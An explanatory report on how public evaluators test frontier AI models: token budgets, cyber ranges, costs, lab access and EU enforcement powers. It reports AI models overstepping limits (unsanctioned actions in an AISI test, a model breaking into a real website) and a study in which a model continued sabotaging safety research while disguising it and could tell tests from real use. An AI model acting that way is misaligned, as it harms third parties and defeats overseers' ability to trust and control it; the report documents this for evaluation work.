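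Each model made five attempts at each task. In the cyber tests, the testers told the model whether it had succeeded and let it keep trying until it did or ran out of tokens. That is fairly realistic for hacking, since attackers usually know whether they have broken in.

Models solved about 8 percent of the capture-the-flag tasks only after the token limit rose above 10 million. All ten models were still improving at 50 million, so even that limit was too low to show their full ability. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

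A small token budget can also make progress look slower. AISI previously estimated that time horizons in its cyber tests were doubling every 4.7 months, using 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the earlier trend were 60 percent steeper, time horizons would double roughly every three months, although the two figures cover different periods.

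The other five sets of tasks had more varied results:

| Test | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
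| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The briefing reports a much larger gain for software engineering, about 25 percent, because it measures from a baseline of 1 million tokens. Many published tests already allow more than that, so they would miss much less of the gain. The FrontierMath gain is also uncertain, because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the benefit varied widely between models.

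### Why more spending helps

An agent uses tokens to explore a network, form a plan, try it and work out what went wrong. With a small token budget, it may have to stop after its first serious mistake. Extra tokens help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing a stolen password. It can't check medical advice this way, which may be why larger token budgets barely helped on HealthBench.

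Longer tasks also require more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. By the same relationship, a week's work would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

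Higher spending doesn't always produce a higher score, however. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, success rose with spending. But on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models. Rankings can also reverse as the budget changes, according to *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026). An evaluator that compares two models at a single budget may therefore misjudge which is more dangerous.

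AISI still runs some tests with small token budgets. In July 2026, it compared models with downloadable weights against closed ones on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. This takes at most 875 million tokens per model, compared with 17.5 billion at the larger limit. Keeping the old limit makes new scores comparable with earlier ones, but the results provide little evidence of what an attacker using more tokens could do.

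### One model at two budgets

AISI had already tested larger token budgets with Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, their March 2026 study, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an example, AISI said that a model that solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30 percent with 50 million.

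Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. The success rate at a budget of *b* million tokens is then:

5 + 5.4 × log₂(*b* / 2)

At the 50-million limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The table assumes that cost is proportional to the limit and that the evaluator makes five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 in all.

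| Token limit | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost of 355 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $142 |
| 8 million | 16% | $1.60 | $568 |
| 32 million | 27% | $6.40 | $2,272 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10.00 | $3,550 |

Suppose a government asks for stronger safeguards whenever a model solves more than 20 percent of these tasks. The model is well below that threshold with 2 million tokens, crosses it at about 14 million, and is far above it at 50 million. An evaluator that spent $142 on 2 million tokens would conclude that the model didn't need stronger safeguards, while one that spent $3,550 on 50 million would conclude that it did.

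Many short attempts can sometimes replace a long one. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each 2-million-token attempt, 25 independent attempts have a 72 percent chance of at least one success. Together they use the same number of tokens as one 50-million-token attempt. But if the shortest solution takes 10 million tokens, every short attempt will fail. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget this way worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks in which the agent works step by step inside a computer system, as it does when hacking a network.

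### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Over 2026, the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges went from too hard for any model to too easy for the best ones. The institute first tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a 32-step range called The Last Ones, with 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the token limit to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent. The best single attempt reached step 22.

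In April, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had provided for testing, became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version succeeded in six of ten. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had previously completed, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

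A skilled person would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. The number of attempts also mattered. If the first version of Mythos Preview had a 30 percent chance of completing the test on each attempt, an evaluator that could afford only three attempts would have seen no success about a third of the time.

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a fictional research company with separate systems for its corporate, management and research work (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agent had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

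On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

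The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Automated security software protected the machines, but neither people nor AI agents responded to the attack. The testers turned off one Windows protection because it worked poorly in the simulation. The network was also small and lacked the cloud services that most organizations use.

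A router setup error also gave the agents more access than AISI intended. They could disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. That probably made the task easier, though it doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two newer models still had to research the systems they found and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

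In September, Irregular's private assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". But two months later, the same model beat Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every completed run. Zero Energy may not count as fully hardened, since it had a setup error and no defenders.

### What the $168 leaves out

The $168 is the median cost of one successful run by one model. All 23 successful Zero Energy runs by the two models would have cost about $6,700 at the median. The failed GPT-5.6 Sol runs added to that total, and a failed run can be expensive because the agent may keep going until it reaches its limit. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

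Building the range almost certainly cost much more. AISI hasn't published how many people worked on Zero Energy, but five technical staff at the top of its pay scale would cost about $570,000 for five months, including pensions and payroll taxes. That is around 85 times the estimated cost of the 23 successful runs. The $570,000 excludes the fee for SpecterOps, the American security company that helped build the range, and the time of NCSC staff who reviewed the design.

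The price per evaluation depends on how many models a range can usefully test. Spread over 20 models, $570,000 comes to $28,500 each, but if the range is useful for only three, it comes to $190,000 each. Zero Energy distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, and it could still show how far other labs' models have come. But once a model succeeds every time, testers can't tell whether the next one is better, except that it may finish faster or more cheaply.

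Other tests are also becoming too easy. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in tests of network attacks and of finding and exploiting software flaws. Its predecessor had scored 94 and 85 percent, respectively. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warned that capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation, the point at which models score too highly for a test to tell them apart. RAND recommends ranges with active defenders. These would be more realistic, but an evaluator would have to pay people to defend the network or build agents that could do it consistently.

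Staff then have to work out what happened. Twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs at the median of 73.1 million tokens would total about 880 million, although much of that is usually the agent rereading its earlier work. Testers need to check for cheating, identify which weaknesses the agent used, and determine whether it needed the setup error. AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests from November 10 to 13 and published its report 18 days after they ended. Analysis may not explain the whole delay, since publishing details of an attack also requires care.

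Correcting the router and repeating the 23 successful runs would cost about another $6,700 in model usage. If two staff members spent two weeks on the new transcripts, their time would cost about $21,000. Computing is therefore a modest part of this evaluation's cost, even though the result would not have appeared with a much smaller token budget.

### When the tasks last for days

Those proportions may not last. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR uses a 50 percent success rate, so its horizons aren't directly comparable with AISI's 80 percent figures.

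At that rate, the length of task needed to challenge a model grows about tenfold in a year. Based on AISI's relationship between human time and tokens, each attempt would then probably need five to ten times as many tokens. Falling token prices could offset some of the added cost, but longer tasks also take more human work. To establish that a task takes a skilled person 27 hours, an evaluator must pay that person for more than three working days, and probably pay several people because their speeds differ. Many valuable tasks also have no single correct answer, so specialists have to judge the results.

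At the Zero Energy price of roughly $2.30 per million tokens, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost $2,300. AISI cites a test in which a model used up to that many to rebuild software, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. Five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost about $800,000. The $84 million estimate for the US center would allow much less than that, roughly $475,000 per model for all testing compute.

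### Keeping agents inside the test

Stronger agents also cost more to contain. In AISI's July 2026 incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a real attacker would, but had no system designed to watch the test as it ran.

The repairs took staff time as well as new equipment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said several of its teams worked on the changes with support from the NCSC. Staff also began auditing past evaluations for similar behavior they might have missed, and AISI planned an outside review by METR. In October, AISI published a separate study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. A few days of testing led to months of work for people who could otherwise have been preparing new evaluations.

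Private testers have had the same problem. OpenAI described a test by Irregular in which a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. Someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the evaluations and started an audit. A public evaluator that hires a contractor therefore still has to pay for containment and needs someone who can check the contractor's setup.

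Poor isolation can also make results unreliable. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents used. RAND observed a model saving time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in. If one run can help the next, repeated successes are no longer independent evidence, so evaluators have to reset the range between runs and keep simultaneous agents apart.

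Tighter controls can also make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look up a newly published flaw or download a specialist tool, so it may appear less capable than it would be if an attacker were using it. Testers can provide copies of the tools it is likely to need, but someone has to choose and update them. A more expensive option is to allow limited internet access, with live monitoring and staff ready to stop the run.

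### Where the computing power comes from

Evaluators can run a model with downloadable weights on their own chips. But most closed models run on servers that the lab owns or rents, so evaluators need an account, a high usage limit and permission to switch off the safeguards.

Britain has provided for the first kind. The government's UK Compute Roadmap, published in July 2025, guarantees AISI dedicated computing power, so it shouldn't have to compete with universities for time on public machines. AISI can use this to test and fine-tune Chinese models with downloadable weights, run models that grade answers, and develop new tests. It couldn't run GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI handed over the weights.

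The US center's position is less secure because its 2027 budget request has no separate line for computing. The center can pay for cloud services from its appropriation, and it could ask other agencies for computing time, such as on the Energy Department's supercomputers. Working with Britain also helps. In July 2026 the two evaluators published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to the AI Security Institute. This was a month after the center reportedly stopped issuing public reports.

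For a closed model, the lab can give an evaluator free credits to cover the tokens used in a test. METR has accepted free access and credits from labs but refused payment for its evaluations. Labs most often provide credits when they have agreed to the test and want the results. An evaluator that tests a released model on its own initiative may have to pay the normal price.

Free credits save a public evaluator little on a test like Zero Energy, since $6,700 is trivial for an institute with a budget of at least £60 million. They would matter much more, especially to the US center, for tests that use billions of tokens. But a lab that provides credits can limit them, and an evaluator that has to ask for more reveals something about the size and timing of its tests. An evaluator with enough money can avoid this by paying to use a released model.

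### Will AI agents make testing cheaper?

Running a model on a given task is already getting cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run cost 61 percent less than GPT-6 Astra's. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost less than those of the previous model. McFadyen and colleagues analyzed six sets and found that in four of them, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. An evaluator that only repeated last year's tests would probably have a smaller computing bill.

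Agents and better software can save labor too. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps staff follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, so smaller evaluators don't have to build every network themselves. *RangeFactory* (2026) proposes a way to build multi-step ranges at scale. An agent that can repair its own hacking tools could also help engineers set up machines and write new tasks.

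The savings will be largest for routine tests that several evaluators can share. For the newest models, much of the savings will go into harder tests, because the progress that makes an engineer's assistant cheaper also makes the old range too easy. Agents that design or grade tests for their own model family introduce a new risk, since they may share its blind spots. A person still has to check that the task is solvable, that the network is isolated and that an apparent success is real. In July, AISI published a case study on using frontier models to look for configuration errors in its research platform, but setup errors still affected the tests that led to its incident that month and, later, Zero Energy.

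AISI is working on ways to forecast a model's performance at a large budget from runs with smaller budgets. This could work well for a suite of 71 tasks, where a model usually solves some at every budget and its success rate forms a curve. It would be much harder for a test like Zero Energy. If a model fails every run at the smaller budgets, its success rate is zero at each of them, and evaluators can't tell whether it would break in with a larger budget.

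## Access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic decides who can use Claude Mythos Preview, so the UK institute could not have tested it with money and computing power alone. In April 2026 the company shared the model with the institute and with dozens of businesses. The American agency that helps protect banks and power plants from hackers had to wait about nine weeks for access.

### From the announcement to the first public test

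Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. The date comes from the model's system card, the safety document a lab publishes with a new model.

Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that attackers could use the same ability. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Many of them had already been using it for several weeks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in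 credits to pay for this work.

Some government testers also had Claude Mythos Preview before the announcement. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had given the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", to test for risks such as hacking, weapons and manipulation. It used the results in its risk assessment but did not name the groups. The Star reported that the UK institute was the only non-American government body with access for safety testing. If more than one government organization tested the model, as Anthropic's wording implies, at least one was American, most likely the US center.

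The UK institute published its findings on April 13, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a clear advance. It solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, and no model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a long simulated attack on a company network.

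The institute also said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute did not check Anthropic's most alarming claim, that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. It planned to measure models' performance on real-world systems later.

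Six days was fast enough because only about 50 organizations had the model. If Anthropic had released it to everyone on April 7, attackers would have had it for six days before the institute's public warning.

### Uneven access in Washington

Federal agencies had a political problem as well as a technical one. President Trump had banned them from working with Anthropic, and the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" during a long dispute with it.

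On the day of the announcement, an Anthropic official said the company had been briefing the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). On April 14, Politico reported that the US center was actively testing the model's hacking ability despite the ban. Reuters relayed the story in *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) but could not immediately confirm it. By April 16, the White House was negotiating with Anthropic over wider federal use, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

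On April 21, two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still did not have the model. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had labeled Anthropic a risk. The Treasury was negotiating for access. According to the Institute for Progress, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had summoned bank heads to an urgent meeting in the days after the announcement.

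CISA is one of the main bodies that should act on a public evaluator's warning, though it is not an evaluator itself, because companies that run essential services look to it for threat information and help deciding what to fix first. CISA could learn from Anthropic's briefing that Mythos Preview was dangerous, but it needed access to the model to find out which of the systems it protects had flaws the model could exploit.

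Nobody has publicly explained the delay, and CISA and Anthropic declined to comment to Axios. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director had told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether these constraints slowed CISA's efforts to get access. The national cyber director was among the officials negotiating for civilian agencies, so the decision may not have been Anthropic's alone.

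Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations on June 2, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). CISA got full access to the model about a week later, but the White House still had not set clear rules for how the agency should use it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The NSA, which was using Mythos 5, was among those affected, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The administration first restored access to Mythos 5 for around 100 organizations and later lifted the controls more broadly.

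### What the US center did

The US center's role in the episode is less clear than the UK institute's. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Mythos Preview fits that description, but NIST did not name any models.

The center does not appear to have published any findings on Mythos Preview. It may have shared findings with officials privately, which would help the government but leave outsiders unable to judge how thorough the tests were. By contrast, security experts widely cited the British results, and companies outside Anthropic's program could use them to decide how urgently to improve their defenses.

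The center also seems to have tested the newer model only days before the June shutdown. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic. According to Transformer, the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision to impose controls, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Even early access to a model, then, doesn't guarantee that decision-makers will wait for the test results before acting.

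### Levels of access

Testers with access to a model may still be unable to answer important questions about it. The table shows what each kind of access adds and which kinds the two evaluators are known to get for closed models.

| Access | What it lets testers study | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | How the model treats a normal customer | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | What the model can do for someone who gets past the safeguards | Yes, in at least some tests | Frequently |
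| Visible reasoning | Whether the model's reasoning matches its actions | For some labs' models | Unclear |
| Internal documents | Problems the lab saw in its own use | Unclear | Unclear |
| Model weights | The model's inner workings, on the tester's own machines | No known case | No known case |
| Training information | Whether training could have distorted the results | No | Unclear |

Ordinary use means having the same kind of account as any customer, with all safeguards on. It is good for testing the safeguards, but when a model refuses to write an attack, the tester does not learn whether it could have written one.

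In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted for a small group of trusted partners. A tester with only Fable 5 could learn a lot about the blocks but little about the model's abilities in the blocked areas. The AI Security Institute has had some filters switched off for its cyber tests, and NIST reports that labs often give the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards.

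A model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. Labs can withhold it even from testers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

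*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a later study by Britain's AISI, put Mythos Preview and other models partway through a task in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In 65 percent of the cases where it continued, it reasoned about sabotage while making its work look harmless, compared with 5 to 8 percent for the older models. Testers could not have measured this without seeing the models' reasoning. None of the models started sabotaging research unprompted, but that result is less reassuring because all of them could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

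Internal documents matter because a lab watches its model for far longer than any outside tester. Anthropic saw the most concerning behavior of Mythos Preview only after employees began using it under monitoring, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long tasks across many connected systems were hard to examine in a short test. An evaluator with only a few weeks for experiments would need the lab's usage records and incident reports to learn about such behavior.

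Anthropic publishes a risk report on the model with some passages removed. It promised to show the removed text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. This is a useful check, though Anthropic still chooses the reviewers.

Testers with a model's weights could run it on their own secure machines, where the lab could not see their questions. They could also study what happens inside the model as it works, repeat a test years later, and keep testing if the lab suddenly cut off access. When Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 in June, any evaluator using it through the company's service would have had to stop. NIST's agreements allow testing in classified environments, but the agency has not announced whether this ever involves handing over weights.

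The UK institute does not learn how labs train their leading models, so its testers cannot rule out that a model was trained on tasks very like theirs, which would make it look more capable than it is. They also can't tell whether training has taught the model to write reassuring reasoning. Anthropic itself disclosed in the system card that, late in its evaluation, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and trusting its reasoning too much. An outside tester without the training records would have had little chance of finding such a problem.

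### The voluntary agreements

Access to closed models in both countries depends on agreements that labs can decline to sign. The US center announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding).

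On May 5, 2026, the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That brought the number of companies to five, though Meta was not among those NIST named. NIST described the main terms in its announcement:

- **Timing.** The center can test models before and after their public release. NIST mentioned no minimum number of days.
- **Confidentiality.** Testing can take place in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies may take part. NIST did not describe how the center protects company secrets.
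- **Publication.** NIST promised information-sharing but no public reports, and did not say whether a company can review or block one.
- **Fixes.** The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a company can decide not to act on what the testers find.

NIST presented the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with changing technology. That is an advantage, since a contract that listed particular tests would soon be out of date. But flexible terms give the center little basis for demanding more time if a lab offers it three days of access instead of three weeks.

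The Commerce Department's page about the new agreements had disappeared by May 11, and the link later led to the center's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation, and there is no sign that it canceled the agreements.

The UK institute has partnerships with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a memorandum with the US center on sharing research and model testing. If a lab withheld a model from Britain, the memorandum could still give the institute some information about it, but American officials would have to agree to pass it on.

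### How long testers get

Public information about the length of pre-deployment testing is poor. Neither Anthropic's description of external testing nor the UK institute's post gives the date the institute received Mythos Preview. If the institute got the model on the same day as Anthropic's employees, it had 42 days before the announcement and 48 before it published its post. It may have received the model later and had much less time.

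Four releases from 2026 show how much access can vary, even between models from the same lab:

| Model and lab | Launch | Known public testing before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | April 7, to selected partners | UK institute, and probably the US center |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic | Early June | UK institute; the US center's timing is unclear |
| Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | September 1, to selected partners | Reportedly none by the UK institute |
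| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Around early September | UK institute |

The Mythos 5.1 case comes from a Financial Times report, which TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarized without verifying. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a lab had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organizations did get access. The first claim can only be true of labs that normally cooperate, since many Chinese models reach public evaluators at the same time as everyone else. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the safer claim that it was a first for Anthropic's models.

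Anthropic did not explain its decision. British officials feared that American labs were becoming protectionist. The Trump administration's reported request to keep unreleased models from Britain supports that explanation, though the administration later dropped the request. The Cabinet Office played down the problem, telling ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just a week earlier.

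Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that any British AI strategy that relies on the UK institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, instead blamed the voluntary system and called for mandatory testing. McBride's objection is harder to answer, because a British testing law would not help much against an American order not to share.

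Testing once before launch would not be enough even if every lab allowed plenty of time. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May the UK institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did markedly better than the one it had reported on a month earlier. Both versions had the same name, so someone who relied on the April report would have underestimated the newer one. This makes the right to test after release, which the American agreements include, almost as important as early access.

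### What labs give and what they get

Labs have good reasons to cooperate with outside testers. Testers find weaknesses that a lab can fix before criminals exploit them, and they make the lab's claims more believable. The UK institute's results independently supported part of Anthropic's statement that its own product was too dangerous to release, which skeptics could have dismissed as advertising.

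A lab can also use access to bargain with the government. ITPro reported that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access in order to end the June export controls. The government therefore had considerable leverage over a lab even though no law required tests. But the White House and the Commerce Department held that leverage, and the US center could not use it to ask for more time or better access.

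Labs have started to supply public bodies with computing power and technical support as well as models. On October 24, 2026, the British government announced a new AI biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing power, model credits and access to relevant models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Neither company is giving cash, but at face value their contributions could make up two-thirds of the laboratory's resources.

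The companies are probably giving up less than the credits' face value. In April, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens. At that price, £100 million would buy about 1.1 trillion tokens, which presumably cost Anthropic much less to produce than it charges. The credits could still be very valuable to scientists who could not otherwise afford to use the best models on a large scale.

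The government listed the biosecurity laboratory separately from the UK institute, so the companies are not directly paying the institute's testers. The severity of the conflict of interest depends on what the laboratory does. If it uses the models to develop vaccines or track diseases, the companies are much like any other supplier offering a discount. If it also judges whether the models help people make biological weapons, it will be assessing the two companies that supply most of its computing. Having two rival suppliers helps a little, because the laboratory could lose one and keep working, but both companies benefit if it finds their models safe enough to sell.

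### Whether labs have softened the findings

There is no public evidence that Anthropic softened the UK institute's findings on Mythos Preview. The institute published the sabotage results, which were unflattering to the model, even though they came from what it called an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". In the summer, it disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in its July security incident.

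This evidence is limited because outsiders have no drafts to compare with the published reports and cannot see the results that the institute shares only with companies and certain government agencies. A lab could have influenced which findings stayed private without changing the published ones. There is even less evidence for the US center, which has apparently published nothing about the model.

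A lab could also punish an evaluator by withholding its next model. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, though it launched the model five weeks after the UK institute discovered the July incident. The reported request from the Trump administration is a more likely explanation than retaliation. OpenAI, which also had a model involved in the incident, still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release and run GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November.

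## The European AI Office: testing backed by law

In Britain and the US, evaluators can test a closed model only if the lab agrees. The European Union can order a company to open its model for testing and fine it for refusing. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules under the AI Act of 2024. They apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that provide these models must assess and reduce large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

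### What the office can demand

| Article | Power | What a company may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Information | Hand over documents and answer questions |
| 92 | Evaluation | Let the office, or experts it appoints, test the model |
| 93 | Corrective measures | Fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fines | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

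According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office would normally start at the top of this list. It can evaluate a model if the company's documents don't settle whether the company is obeying the law, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It first has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states (*Article 92*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can legally bind the company to any promises it offers.

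Three percent of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3 percent ceiling to those failures too.

The AI Act specifies little about access beyond mentioning programming interfaces and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, is far more specific and lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can demand everything the company's own employees can use. It can also set minimum connection speeds and make the company switch off logging that would reveal the test questions.

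On paper, this is more than the UK institute or the US center is known to get from any lab. The AI Office can also demand information about training under Article 91, which the UK institute doesn't get.

Under the same regulation, if the Commission sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

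### The first months of enforcement

Companies' duties under these rules began on August 2, 2025, and the office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, as planned. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed other parts of the AI Act. Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

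The office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how labs keep people or AI from stealing their models and how much access they give outside evaluators. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a first request can expect a second, and it can be fined for ignoring that one.

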